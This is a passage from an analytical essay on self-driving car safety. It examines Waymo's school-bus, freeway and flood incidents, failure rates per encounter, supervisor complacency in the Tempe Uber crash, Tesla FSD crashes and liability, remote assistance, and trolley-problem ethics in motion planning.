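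In May Waymo suspended service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were entering flooded streets. The April limits applied to faster roads, so the cars may not have broken them, but water on a slow street can also strand a car. Such limits depend on knowing in advance where the water will be, and a storm can flood streets that no map marks as flood-prone.

### Familiar hazards, wrong priorities

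Any list of hazards would have included school buses, roadworks and floods, unlike the rare situations in the previous section that designers fail to foresee. School buses run twice a day on published timetables, and every American driver learns the rule about them. The Phoenix road closures were planned. Collecting increasingly strange examples would therefore not have been the obvious way to prevent these failures.

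In several of the incidents the car had also correctly detected the hazard, including the water and the bus it had stopped for. It then chose wrongly between two goals that are both usually sensible. Drivers should normally get out of the way of priority vehicles, avoid obstacles on a freeway, and keep moving through a shallow puddle, but the software followed these goals where something else should have overruled them.

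That makes the faults hard to remove permanently. Engineers can give construction zones more weight against other hazards, as Waymo did in June, but the right weight varies with the circumstances. With too little weight, the car swerves between the cones to avoid a stopped truck, and with too much, it might brake hard in fast traffic because of a few cones on the shoulder. Each correction handles the conflicts that engineers have tested, but others can arise on the road. The incidents in October and November may have been examples, though Waymo hasn't published enough to tell.

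The Phoenix and Bay Area incidents were also a small-scale example of the correlated failure described earlier. Five of the Phoenix incidents happened on one day, and all seven of the Bay Area incidents happened on another. If one in every hundred cars passing the Bay Area closures that day was a Waymo, human drivers making the same mistake as often would have put nearly 700 more cars among the construction crews.

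### Why the crash statistics missed it

No one was hurt in the freeway incidents or at the school buses, so neither problem shows up in Waymo's injury-crash rate. Even a death on a freeway wouldn't have affected the company's published comparison with human drivers, because that comparison excludes freeways. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* reported the state's ban and also noted that Waymo's crash rate per mile was falling.

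A lack of injuries is weak evidence that the behaviour was harmless. The formula in RAND's calculation applies to illegal passes of school buses as well as to miles. Thirty passes without an injury rule out, with 95% confidence, only a risk above about 10% per pass. A 1% risk per pass would be appalling, but there would still be a 74% chance of no injury in 30 passes.

According to Waymo's filing, the sensors and software for avoiding pedestrians kept working while the cars drove past the buses, which is a better reason to think the risk was low. A car with those systems working is much less dangerous than one whose driver is looking at a phone. But a child can run out from in front of a bus too late for any car to stop. In January a Waymo struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries, according to The Texas Tribune (2026).

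Other records showed problems that were missing from the crash statistics. Austin has cameras on all 519 of its school buses. The city also keeps a public list of problems with self-driving cars. By March 2026 the list had 230 entries, which included cars blocking traffic and ignoring police officers as well as collisions. Waymo found some incidents through its monitoring before anyone complained, including the first known case of the bus fault, in which a car slowed to 5 mph and drove on. Without these sources, a fleet could have repeated the mistake for years while its safety figures improved.

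### Failures per encounter

A better measure is the share of stopped buses that a car passes illegally. The failure rate per mile mixes this with something that has nothing to do with how well the car drives:

failures per mile = encounters per mile × failures per encounter

Suppose a fleet drives a million miles, meets 1,000 stopped school buses and drives past two of them without stopping. That is two failures per million miles, or one for every 500 buses. If the fleet then drives another three million miles late at night, when no school buses are running, its rate falls to 0.5 failures per million miles, but the risk to a child at a bus stop is the same because the cars still fail to stop for one bus in 500.

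In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA asked Waymo how many times each of its cars had encountered a stopped school bus. The only public figure is much vaguer and comes from Waymo's safety chief, Mauricio Peña, who said in January that the cars "safely navigate thousands of school bus encounters weekly" (Education Week, 2026).

If "thousands" a week means 3,000, the cars had about 60,000 encounters with school buses in the first 20 weeks of the school year. The 30 known violations in Austin and Atlanta would then be one failure in 2,000 encounters. But that counts only recorded violations. If a tenth of the encounters were in Austin, where every bus has a camera, the 24 violations there would be one in 250. Peña also didn't say what counts as an encounter. Including buses that were driving normally, which a car doesn't have to wait for, would make the failure rate look much lower.

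This measure gives results quickly because stopped buses are far more common than deaths. If the fault caused one failure in 2,000 encounters, 6,000 encounters without a failure would show with 95% confidence that the rate had fallen. At 3,000 encounters a week, that would take two weeks. Showing that the rate had fallen below one in 20,000 would take 20 weeks. Someone would have to check every encounter, including those that no bus camera recorded, but the cars have their own cameras.

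The calculation doesn't account for differences between encounters. The Atlanta car came out of a side street, while the car in Austin on 12 January was facing the bus from the opposite direction. A fleet could handle thousands of buses on straight roads and still fail at every side street, so testers need a separate count for each kind of approach. Failures also differ in seriousness. Passing a bus after the last child has sat down is illegal, but it is far less dangerous than passing one while a student is crossing.

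### What human drivers do at the same bus

Human drivers in Austin pass stopped school buses a little over 7,000 times a year. On 12 January, five cars driven by people and one Waymo passed a school bus that was loading students, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by federal accident investigators. The Waymo was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars passed the bus while the Waymo waited, and a fourth passed before the remote worker answered.

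Even so, the average driver probably did better than Waymo that autumn. Austin would have had roughly 3,500 violations in the five months in which Waymo had 24, so Waymo's share was about 0.7%. If its cars made up less than 0.7% of the traffic that met stopped buses, they were illegally passing them more often than average. Nobody has published the real share, but Waymo had between 2,000 and 3,100 cars spread over five metropolitan areas, and its Austin fleet seems too small to have made up 0.7% of the city's traffic at school hours. Since March, Waymo seems to have done better than the average driver, at least by the number of tickets.

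Travis Pickford, an assistant chief of the school district's police, told the Texas Tribune that people tend not to reoffend once they have had a ticket, whereas "the Waymos were not learning". The district's figures support his point about people. It had 10,000 to 12,000 violations a year before it put cameras on its buses in 2024, and its transport director credits much of the fall since then to fewer repeat offenders.

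Pickford's comparison is a little unfair to Waymo. Twenty-five tickets in seven months would be shocking for one person, but no person meets as many buses as a fleet does. But a fleet should also learn faster than people do. Austin has to teach its human drivers one at a time, and new ones keep arriving, whereas Waymo had to correct only one piece of software, which it controlled completely. The correction still took months longer than the company said it had.

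### How good is Waymo's defence?

When reporters asked about the school buses, Waymo pointed to its crash record, including 12 times fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than human drivers have. That record doesn't address the complaint, but it is relevant to the Austin school district's request to keep the cars off the road for a little over eight hours each school day. By Waymo's benchmark, human drivers in Austin have about 3.2 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 0.52 for its own cars. If passengers had switched to cars with human drivers, there would have been about 2.7 more injury crashes per million miles. Suspending the service could therefore have led to more injuries, even if fewer children were frightened.

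A full suspension was not the only alternative, which weakens the argument. Waymo could have kept its cars away from streets with bus stops during those hours, or rerouted them whenever they detected a stopped bus. It did something similar for floods, within a day and without waiting for a regulator. It also took its cars off the freeways in May, nearly six months before California ordered it to. For school buses, where children were at risk, it relied only on the software fix.

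Waymo deserves credit for finding the cause of the bus fault within weeks and for filing recalls that describe its mistakes in some detail. It told Engadget (*Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*) that the November recalls were "standard steps" in refining its technology as it moves into more complex driving. This is partly fair, since no amount of testing would have uncovered every conflict between priorities. But a second recall for the same behaviour five months after the first suggests that Waymo had not shown its remedy worked before it returned the cars to service.

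California now requires that evidence for both emergency vehicles and construction zones before it will lift the ban. Waymo is continuing its freeway tests with specialists behind the wheel. To show with 95% confidence that its cars enter fewer than one closure in 1,000, Waymo would need about 3,000 encounters without a mistake. The tests need many different closures, because cars running identical software will tend to make the same choice at the same set of cones. Some closures should include a stopped truck or another hazard that gives the car a reason to swerve.

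## Can a human supervisor catch the machine's mistakes?

A human supervisor can catch many of the machine's mistakes but is likely to miss the ones that are rare and leave only a second or two to react.

Companies keep people involved in two ways. In its current freeway tests, Waymo puts a person in the driver's seat who can brake or steer at any moment, but people in that role tend to stop paying attention. Its driverless cars rely on remote assistance from workers who concentrate when a car needs help but can't do anything about an emergency that is over in two seconds.

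### Why people stop watching

People supervising an automated system tend to stop checking it properly when it rarely fails, which psychologists call automation complacency. Researchers have observed it in simulated industrial monitoring, air traffic control and aviation crashes, according to NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the federal report on a death in Tempe, Arizona. The research also indicates that people are worse at noticing failures when failures are rare.

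A driver's loss of attention can cancel out improvements in the software. Suppose a system makes a dangerous mistake every 100 miles, and its driver, who has learned not to trust it, misses one mistake in 1,000. The car then has one uncorrected mistake every 100,000 miles. A later version makes a mistake only every 10,000 miles, but the driver has relaxed and misses one in five. The car now has an uncorrected mistake every 50,000 miles, so it is twice as dangerous even though the software makes mistakes 100 times less often. These numbers are invented, and with a smaller loss of attention the car would have become safer.

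A driver who notices a mistake still needs time to understand the scene and brake, and at 70 mph a car travels 31 metres every second. The Tempe crash provides unusually exact figures for how much time a supervisor might get, because the car recorded both the road and the person at the wheel.

### The death in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a wide road, away from any crosswalk. The car was a Volvo SUV fitted with Uber's experimental driving system, and an employee sat in the driver's seat to supervise it. The National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the last six seconds before the crash.

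| Seconds before impact | The software | The operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Had not yet detected the woman | Looked down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Detected her and classified her as a vehicle | Was looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switched several times between "vehicle" and "other" | Was looking down |
| 2.6 | Classified her as a bicycle | Was looking down |
| 1.5 | Classified her as an unknown object partly in the car's lane, and planned to steer around it | Was looking down |
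| 1.2 | Recognised an emergency and held back the brakes for one second | Looked up about 0.2 seconds later |
| 0.2 | Sounded an alert and began a plan to slow down gradually | Was looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Handed over control | Turned the steering wheel |

The car hit the woman at 39 mph. The sensors had detected her in good time, but the software never correctly predicted her path. Each time it changed its classification of her, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not use them to calculate her movement. It treated unknown objects as stationary and predicted that vehicles and bicycles would travel along their lane. It never classified her as a pedestrian, because Uber had not designed it to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

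Uber had added the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. The operator got no warning during that second. After the delay, the system would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision, not if it could only make it less severe.

Judging by the speeds in the log, the Volvo was about 22 metres from the woman when the software recognised the emergency, and it needed about 21 metres to stop under full braking. No person could have reacted within the remaining metre. The software might just have braked in time, but Uber had designed it to wait for the human supervisor to act.

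The NTSB estimates that even without a warning, an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to see the woman and start to respond. But this operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She was looking down for 34% of the time the car was moving, and she looked down 23 times in the last three minutes. On an earlier lap, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds straight on the same stretch of road, and nothing had happened. She had completed the route 73 times with the system driving.

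The operator in the Tempe crash chose to watch television, so her behaviour doesn't show how well a conscientious supervisor would do. Uber's earlier record is more encouraging. From September 2016 until the Tempe crash, its cars had 37 crashes and other incidents while driving themselves, and in 33 of them another vehicle hit the Uber car. In one of the others, the operator took over to avoid an oncoming vehicle and hit a parked car, which was probably less harmful. The record doesn't show how many mistakes the operators caught, because there is usually no crash to report when an operator catches one.

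Uber had also removed several protections that didn't depend on one person's attention. The Volvo came with its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, but these switched off whenever Uber's system was driving, partly because the two sets of radar might have interfered with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's path with its own system active. The car missed her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo assumed that its sensors worked perfectly, and it had a commercial interest in the result. But when Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, recreated the crash on a track with a dummy, the same model of car either avoided the dummy or slowed down considerably.

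Until about five months before the crash, Uber put two operators in each car, one to watch the road and one to take notes. It then gave both jobs to one person. Cameras recorded the operators, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings. When testing resumed in December 2018, Uber brought back the second operator, kept Volvo's emergency braking on, and installed a camera system that alerted operators who looked away for several seconds.

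### Supervised Teslas

Uber's operator was a trained employee, whereas Tesla relies on its customers to supervise Full Self-Driving (FSD). FSD is a Level 2 system, and Tesla says it "requires a fully attentive driver", according to Land Line's *Tesla ‘Full Self-Driving’ crashes pile up in California*.

On 13 October 2026 a Tesla drove through a line of cones and flares on a closed freeway in Fairfield, California, and hit a parked patrol car, seriously injuring two officers. KQED's *After Sleeping Tesla Driver Crashes Into Patrol Car, CHP Investigates* reported that the driver told the authorities he had fallen asleep with the car in self-driving mode. Nobody had independently confirmed that Tesla's Full Self-Driving software was on, according to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026). If it was, the software drove into the closure, and the monitoring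 system didn't wake the driver or stop the car in time.

Nine days later, a Tesla killed a 71-year-old man on Interstate 80 in nearby Vallejo. The California Highway Patrol's preliminary account, reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Self-driving Tesla hits and kills 71-year-old pedestrian on California freeway*, relies on the car's dashcam video. At about 2:35 a.m., the man walked from the right shoulder into the path of the Tesla, which was travelling at about 70 mph. The car braked and veered left, but its right front corner hit him. At least one other vehicle then ran over him as he lay in the road.

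The main evidence that FSD was on during the Vallejo crash is the driver's own statement, and as of 5 November the police had not published any check of the car's data or decided who was at fault, according to IT之家's *特斯拉美国 FSD 再陷致命事故*. It is also unclear whether the driver or the software braked and steered, as elbalad.news' *وفاة رجل سبعيني في حادث تسلا تثير مخاوف جديدة بشأن القيادة الذاتية* points out. If it was the software, the system might have responded correctly but too late, whereas if it was the driver, the software may have missed the man and the supervisor may have come close to saving him.

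The distance at which the man first became visible also matters. With hard braking, a car at 70 mph needs about 79 metres to stop if the brakes take effect after 0.3 seconds, and about 117 metres if a person takes 1.5 seconds to react. A good automated system could therefore have stopped in time if he was visible from 100 metres, but a typical human driver could not, and neither could have if he stepped out 50 metres ahead.

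Another crash shows why it is worth waiting for the data. It also shows that a driver's power to override the software can cause a crash as well as prevent one. In June 2026 a Tesla ran into a house near Houston and killed a woman inside. Local authorities first reported that the automation was on. Federal investigators then found that the driver had overridden it by pressing the accelerator to the floor and was going faster than 70 mph, according to Engadget's *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash* (2026). The driver said he had passed out.

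Outsiders often can't get crash data. After a Tesla crossed a median in New Jersey and killed a man, the company reported that its driver assistance had been engaged but kept the details out of the public record (Lambert (2026), *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median*). *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) describes similar gaps in federal records. "Engaged" is also a loose term, since the Standing General Order counts automation that switched off up to 30 seconds before impact.

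NHTSA is investigating roughly 3.2 million Teslas. According to Digital Trends, it wants to know whether the cars detect when glare or dust has reduced what their cameras can see, and whether they then warn the driver properly. This matters for supervised driving because a driver who relies on warnings won't get one if the software fails to detect the problem.

### Who pays when the driver wasn't watching

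In April 2019 a driver in Florida using Autopilot, Tesla's older driver-assistance system, bent down to pick up his phone. His car ran a stop sign and a red light at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injuring her boyfriend. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible. Tesla owed about $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages, according to 凤凰网's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026).

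Tesla has appealed, arguing that the driver's recklessness, not a defect in the car, caused the crash (Curley (2026), in *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*). The injured man and the dead woman's estate reply that the jury heard enough evidence to find that defects contributed to the crash and that the driver had been misled about Autopilot's safety (Curley (2026), in *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia have sided with Tesla, at least in asking for lower punitive damages, because they fear such awards discourage useful innovation. The appeal was still pending in November 2026.

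Tesla is right that the driver behaved badly. But drivers predictably stop paying attention when automation usually works, so a company that sells such a system should design for inattention. The jury's decision to split the blame seems more sensible than putting it all on either side, whatever happens to the punitive damages. If drivers always bore the full cost, the company would have little financial reason to install a better attention monitor.

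### What remote staff do

When a driverless car's software can't interpret a situation, a remote worker can look through the car's cameras, answer a question or suggest where to go, but the software still has to drive. Companies that also let remote staff steer and brake add a risk, because the connection may be slow or drop out.

Remote staff are most useful after the danger has passed. The Waymo that struck a child in Santa Monica in January was travelling at 17 mph when she came out quickly from between two queueing vehicles, according to Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026). No worker in another state could have prevented the collision. The NTSB found that a worker in Novi, Michigan, called the emergency services afterwards and later directed the car to the kerb.

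### The wrong answer in Austin

On 12 January 2026, just before eight in the morning, a school bus in Austin had stopped to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. It was daylight and the weather was clear. An empty Waymo coming the other way stopped, as the law required. Its software then sent a question to a remote worker in Novi, more than 1,000 miles away: "is this a school bus with active signals?"

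The worker answered "No". The car drove past the bus with the stop arms still extended, and a car behind it followed.

The earlier school bus violations that Waymo traced to its August update were software errors. In this case, the software had already responded safely, but a human supervisor's wrong answer overrode it. If Waymo had programmed its cars to wait beside any bus when the software was uncertain, this violation wouldn't have happened. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause, and its preliminary account doesn't explain why the supervisor answered incorrectly. Possible reasons include carelessness, a poor picture or a badly designed screen.

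If the worker wrongly says that the signals are off, the car may drive into a child, whereas wrongly saying they are on only makes the car wait a little too long. A company could therefore accept "yes" from one person but require two people to agree on "no". As with Mobileye's two perception systems, this would help much less if the same problem, such as a poor picture, misled both workers. Waymo could also program its software to reject a "no" when the car's own cameras have detected an extended stop arm, although the software presumably sent the question because its detection was uncertain.

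### When every car calls at once

When hundreds of Waymo cars stalled during the San Francisco power cut of December 2025, the difficulty was that so many needed help at the same time. A small staff can handle remote assistance when most cars don't need it at any given moment, but not when the same problem stops many cars at once.

Suppose a city has 800 cars, each car needs help once every two hours, and each request takes a worker one minute. On average, fewer than seven workers are busy, so 15 seems enough. Then the traffic lights fail, and each moving car needs help every five minutes. The 15 workers can release only 15 cars a minute, and each of those cars drives for five minutes before it stops again. Soon about 75 cars are moving and more than 700 are standing still, many of them at junctions. Doubling the staff would get only about 75 more cars moving.

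These figures are invented, but they suggest that a company can't solve the problem just by hiring more people. It needs cars that can handle a dead traffic light without human help, or at least pull out of the way while they wait for it. It could also let one worker answer the same question for every car in the district. That would clear the queue, but a wrong answer like the one in Austin would then reach hundreds of cars at once.

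School Bus Fleet, a trade publication, reports that a Senate investigation has raised concerns about how driverless car companies use remote workers. How the cars behave when no remote worker answers is probably more informative than how many workers are normally on duty.

### Does oversight add safety or move the blame?

An attentive operator in Uber's test car in Tempe would probably have prevented the crash or made it less severe, so human supervision could have helped. But the operator controlled only her own attention. Uber controlled the other protections, including the automatic emergency brakes, the one-second delay in the car's response to emergencies, the use of a second operator, and the in-car cameras, which nobody checked. The NTSB, which doesn't assign legal blame, named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause and Uber's failings as contributing factors.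 Uber's failings matter more for preventing another crash, because operators will get bored whatever a company does, and it can leave the emergency brakes on to protect against their lapses.

The law often holds the driver responsible. NDTV's *Tesla In Full Self-Driving Mode Hits And Kills Elderly Man* notes that drivers in California remain responsible for their cars even when they use driver assistance. That rule is reasonable for somebody who chooses to sleep or watch television. It is much less reasonable if the system drives well for months and then leaves an attentive person one second to prevent a crash, because a supervisor in that position adds little safety and is mostly there to be held responsible.

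Oversight is more likely to add safety when the supervisor has plenty of time and the car can wait safely for a decision. A stationary car that asks about a blocked street meets both conditions. The Waymo in Austin met them too, which shows that these conditions aren't enough if nobody checks the supervisor's answer. It also helps if the supervisor knows what to look for. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, mentions that Waymo could have put safety drivers in its cars when the Austin school district asked it to stay off the roads during school bus hours. A trained employee who watches for school buses for a few hours a day is in a much better position to catch a mistake than a customer who has to watch for any kind of hazard on a long freeway drive.

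Companies could also measure how well their supervisors do. Airport security services add images of fake weapons to real X-ray scans to see whether the screeners notice them. A driverless car company could likewise mix old questions with known answers into its remote workers' queue. As with the freeway closures, answering about 3,000 of these without a mistake would be good evidence of an error rate below one in 1,000. Testing a person in the driver's seat is harder, because nobody should plant dangerous errors on a public road. The test would have to take place on a track or in a simulator, and only after hours of uneventful driving, since a supervisor who has just sat down is still paying attention.

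## Does the car have to choose whom to hit?

No supervisor can step in during the last second before a crash, so what a driverless car does then depends on choices its designers made long before. Cars are seldom in a situation where they can't save everyone and must choose whom to kill, though public debate about the designers' choices has mostly been about that case. Designers also have to decide how fast a car should pass a queue of parents' cars outside a school, and that kind of choice affects far more people.

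### The trolley problem on the road

In the trolley problem, which the philosopher Philippa Foot devised in 1967, a runaway tram is heading for five people. Someone can divert it onto another track, where it would kill one person instead. Utilitarians, who judge an action by its consequences, would divert it. Others object that diverting it would kill a person who was in no danger.

*The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2015) replaces the tram with a driverless car. The car is about to hit several pedestrians and can avoid them only by hitting a passer-by or killing its own passenger. The researchers ran six online surveys in the United States with 1,928 participants in total, and *Science* published the results in 2016.

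| Participants | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 182 | Is it more moral to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians? | 76% said yes |
| 451 | The same, with between 1 and 100 pedestrians | 23% approval for saving one pedestrian, rising with the number saved |
| 259 | How likely are you to buy the car, if a family member is riding with you? (scale to 100) | Median 50 for a car that protects its passengers, 19 for one that sacrifices them |
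| 267 | How would you divide 100 points between types of software? | Self-sacrifice to save ten got a median of 50 for morality, 50 for other people's cars and 33 for one's own |
| 376 | Should the law enforce the sacrifice? (scale to 100) | Below the midpoint in every version |
| 393 | How likely are you to buy a car if the law requires self-sacrifice? (scale to 100) | Median 21, against 59 without the law |

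Participants thus approved of self-sacrificing cars, but mainly for other people to use. Bonnefon and colleagues call this a social dilemma, because everyone would be safer if all cars minimised casualties, but each buyer is safer in a car that protects its owner first. A law requiring cars to minimise casualties could solve that problem, but it might put people off buying driverless cars. Suppose the cars would prevent 1,000 deaths a year, and a self-sacrifice rule would prevent five more. If the rule delayed the cars by a year, it would take 200 years to save as many lives as were lost to the delay.

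These answers came from people who were paid 25 cents to respond to hypothetical questions and had probably never ridden in a driverless car. *What might matter in autonomous cars adoption* (2018) warns against drawing early conclusions from such surveys, since they may not reflect real situations. It also matters who else is in the car. In *Human Biases Preventing The Widespread Adoption Of Self-Driving Cars* (2021), participants who imagined riding alone still slightly preferred the self-sacrificing car.

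The dilemma also looks different for robotaxis. Their passengers don't buy the car or choose its software, though they could still refuse to ride. Often there is also no passenger to sacrifice, since about half of the Waymo cars in the IIHS crash sample were empty.

The Moral Machine, a website built at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, asked similar questions on a far larger scale. Visitors saw a series of unavoidable crashes and chose who should die in each. The potential victims included people and pets. The people differed in number, age, sex, fitness and social status, and some were crossing illegally. Because the site varied these features at random, the researchers could estimate the effect of each one separately. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad et al., 2018) covered about 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. The strongest preferences were for sparing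 people over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. A young character's chance of being spared was 49 percentage points higher than an old one's.

The researchers sorted countries into three broad groups by their answers. The preference for sparing the young was weaker in the "Eastern" group, which includes Japan and China. The "Southern" group, which includes much of Latin America, had a weaker preference for people over pets and a stronger one for women over men. Visitors from countries with weak legal institutions were more lenient towards pedestrians who crossed illegally.

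*Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (Chen, Chu and colleagues, 2026) concludes from such differences that no single ethical system for cars could be accepted everywhere. That may be too pessimistic, because the groups differed mostly in how strongly they held a preference. The visitors were also volunteers, many of them young, educated men, so the results don't show what any country's population thinks.

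Even a worldwide preference wouldn't make a good rule. In 2017 a German government commission on the ethics of automated driving issued 20 principles. One forbids software to weigh potential victims by personal features such as age or sex, which rules out the preference for the young that Moral Machine respondents showed. The commission accepted programming that reduces the number of injuries in general, and it put human life ahead of property.

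The German rule seems right to me­asure people's claims equally, but it needs careful reading.

A car should still slow down more for a child than for an adult, because a child is more likely to run into the road. The car is then using age to predict behaviour, not to decide whose life is worth more.

### Certainty, rarity and the brakes

Chen and colleagues also summarise an objection from the philosophers Sven Nyholm and Jilles Smids, who argued in 2016 that the trolley problem is a poor model of driving. The person diverting the trolley knows who will die, whereas a car has only probabilities that change from moment to moment. In the Tempe crash of 2018, Uber's software never classified the woman as a pedestrian, so a rule about whose life to spare would have been useless. Under a rule of self-sacrifice, a car could even kill its passenger to avoid a plastic bag it had mistaken for a pedestrian.

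Another objection is that braking is usually the best thing to do anyway, and some simple physics supports this for city streets. A car travelling at speed *v* that brakes at *a* needs a distance of *v*²/2*a* to stop. If it instead uses all its grip to move sideways by a distance *w*, that takes √(2*w*/*a*) seconds, during which it travels *v*√(2*w*/*a*) forwards. The two distances are equal when

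*v* = 2√(2*wa*)

Below about 24 mph, the car can stop in less distance than it needs to swerve clear, assuming it must move 2 metres sideways and using the earlier hard-braking figure of 7 metres per second squared. At 70 mph, it needs about 70 metres to stop but only 24 to move aside. This understates the distance needed to swerve because it ignores the time needed to straighten up, but a choice between hitting one thing and swerving into another is clearly possible on a freeway.

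Having to choose whom to hit still seems to be rare. In the three fatal crashes described earlier, the Waymo was waiting in a queue, slowing to turn, or on the other side of the road from the car that first hit the victim. Nothing in the reports suggests that the Waymo had to choose between victims.

Bonnefon and colleagues anticipated this objection and replied that even very unlikely events will happen once there are millions of driverless cars, and that programmers need a rule for them in any case. A human driver who swerves in panic hasn't weighed the options, whereas a company has years to think and then installs the same rule in every car.

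The defenders are right that the car's behaviour is a policy chosen in advance, but the policy doesn't have to rank people. The car could brake hard and swerve only into clear space, which doesn't require it to count pedestrians or guess their ages. In a true trolley case, this rule could let five people die when swerving would have killed one, but if such cases are very rare, it would cause few extra deaths. With a more complicated rule, the car might mistake an ordinary scene for a dilemma and swerve into somebody. Engineers would have to test an end-to-end network for such behaviour, because it may contain no explicit rule for them to read.

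### Dividing up the risk

Chen and colleagues also describe the philosopher Patrick Lin's argument that everyday design decisions matter more than the occasional dilemma. The distance a car keeps from the vehicle ahead and the way it passes a cyclist determine how much risk each person bears.

The designers of the planner in the first section had already made a decision of this kind. The penalties they set for a collision and a delay meant accepting up to a 0.2% chance of hitting a child to avoid a short delay. Few people would call this a trolley problem, but the car would make the same trade-off at every parked van in the city.

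When a car passes a cyclist, for example, it can shift risk from one person to another. The figures below are invented and could stand for deaths per billion passes.

| What the car does | Risk to its passenger | Risk to the cyclist | Risk to an oncoming driver | Total | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes close to the cyclist | 1 | 10 | 1 | 12 | None |
| Moves over towards oncoming traffic | 5 | 4 | 5 | 14 | None |
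| Waits behind until the road is clear | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 20 seconds |

If the car has to pass at once, a planner that minimises total risk passes close, and so does one that protects only the passenger. A planner that gives priority to whoever is worst off moves over, because that lowers the highest individual risk from 10 to 5. Waiting is safer for the cyclist than either way of passing and has the lowest total risk, but it delays the car by 20 seconds and is slightly riskier for the passenger than passing close. The argument over whose life counts for more arises here mainly because of the pressure to pass without waiting.

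*An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger et al., 2022) presents a planner that makes such trade-offs explicit. For each of many possible paths, it estimates each road user's probability of being in a collision and the harm it would do. It then scores the paths on a combination of principles, including low total risk, priority for the worst off and equal treatment, and limits the acceptable risk. Geisslinger and colleagues argue that every motion planner distributes risk among road users, at least implicitly. The advantage of theirs is that a regulator could see how much weight each principle gets and challenge it.

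A later paper, *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026), describes a planner that can switch between road users' perspectives and minimise the risk as each of them would see it. According to the paper, most planners calculate risk only from the car's point of view or assume that it is the same for everyone. The risk can differ because a slow sideswipe that scratches a two-tonne car can kill a cyclist, and because the cyclist knows less than the car's software about what the car will do next.

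Using an explicit planner doesn't settle what is fair. Bonnefon and colleagues ask whether a car should swerve into a wall to avoid a motorcyclist because its passenger is more likely to survive. A planner that minimises expected harm would swerve. By the same reasoning, it would pass closer to a cyclist who wears a helmet than to one who doesn't, which punishes people for protecting themselves. Weighing harms fairly also can't correct a learned prediction that puts the risk to a child far too low.

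### The child in Santa Monica

At about 8:30 am on 23 January 2026, a Waymo dropped off its passenger outside an elementary school in Santa Monica. Now empty, it turned left into 24th Street, where five vehicles were queueing in the opposite lane. A nine-year-old girl got out of the last one, went round its front and hurried across the road, hidden by the large SUV ahead. The Waymo braked from 17 mph but hit her near its front right headlight. She fell, got up and walked to the kerb with minor injuries. This account comes from NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary report based partly on video.

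The car did not face a trolley problem, because the queue of occupied vehicles was on its left and at 17 mph braking takes less distance than swerving. The important factor was how fast the car approached the queue.

Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) says the car was moving at under 6 mph when it hit the girl, and the company's crash report to NHTSA lists the speed as 6 mph. Waymo also said that a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph, according to its peer-reviewed model. An impact at 14 mph has more than five times the energy of one at 6 mph, so if Waymo's estimate is correct, the car's quick reaction spared her a much worse injury.

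The stopping equation shows what would have happened at other speeds. If a child appears at a distance *D*, and the brakes take effect after a delay *t*, the car hits her at

*u* = √(*v*² − 2*a*(*D* − *vt*))

If the amount under the root is negative, the car stops in time. Nobody has published the distance, but it can be estimated from Waymo's figures. Assuming, as in the first section, a delay of 0.3 seconds and braking at 7 metres per second squared, the car needs 5.9 metres to slow from 17 to 6 mph. With the same distance and brakes, a human driver who hits her at 14 mph would have a delay of 0.6 seconds. The table's 17 mph row therefore repeats Waymo's figures, and the other rows are calculated.

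| Approach speed | Impact speed, automated car | Impact speed, attentive human |
|---|---|---|
| 10 mph | Stops in time | Stops in time |
| 12 mph | Stops in time | Stops in time |
| 15 mph | Stops in time | 10 mph |
| 17 mph | 6 mph | 14 mph |
| 20 mph | 13 mph | 19 mph |
| 25 mph | 21 mph | 25 mph |

Waymo's claim about the human driver looks plausible, and even generous to the driver. With the 1.5-second reaction time used in the first section, a person driving at 17 mph would have hit the girl without slowing.

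But the Waymo would have stopped in time at 15 mph. That result hardly depends on the assumed delay or braking, because braking distance grows with the square of speed. With the same braking, stopping from 15 mph takes less distance (15² = 225) than slowing from 17 mph to 6 (17² − 6² = 253), as the car did. An attentive human, reacting half as fast, could have stopped from about 13 mph, and so would have avoided the girl by driving 4 mph slower than the Waymo. The calculation assumes that the girl appears at the same distance each time. She had almost crossed the car's path when it hit her, so she might also have got clear if the car had arrived slightly later.

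### Would a careful driver have been slower already?

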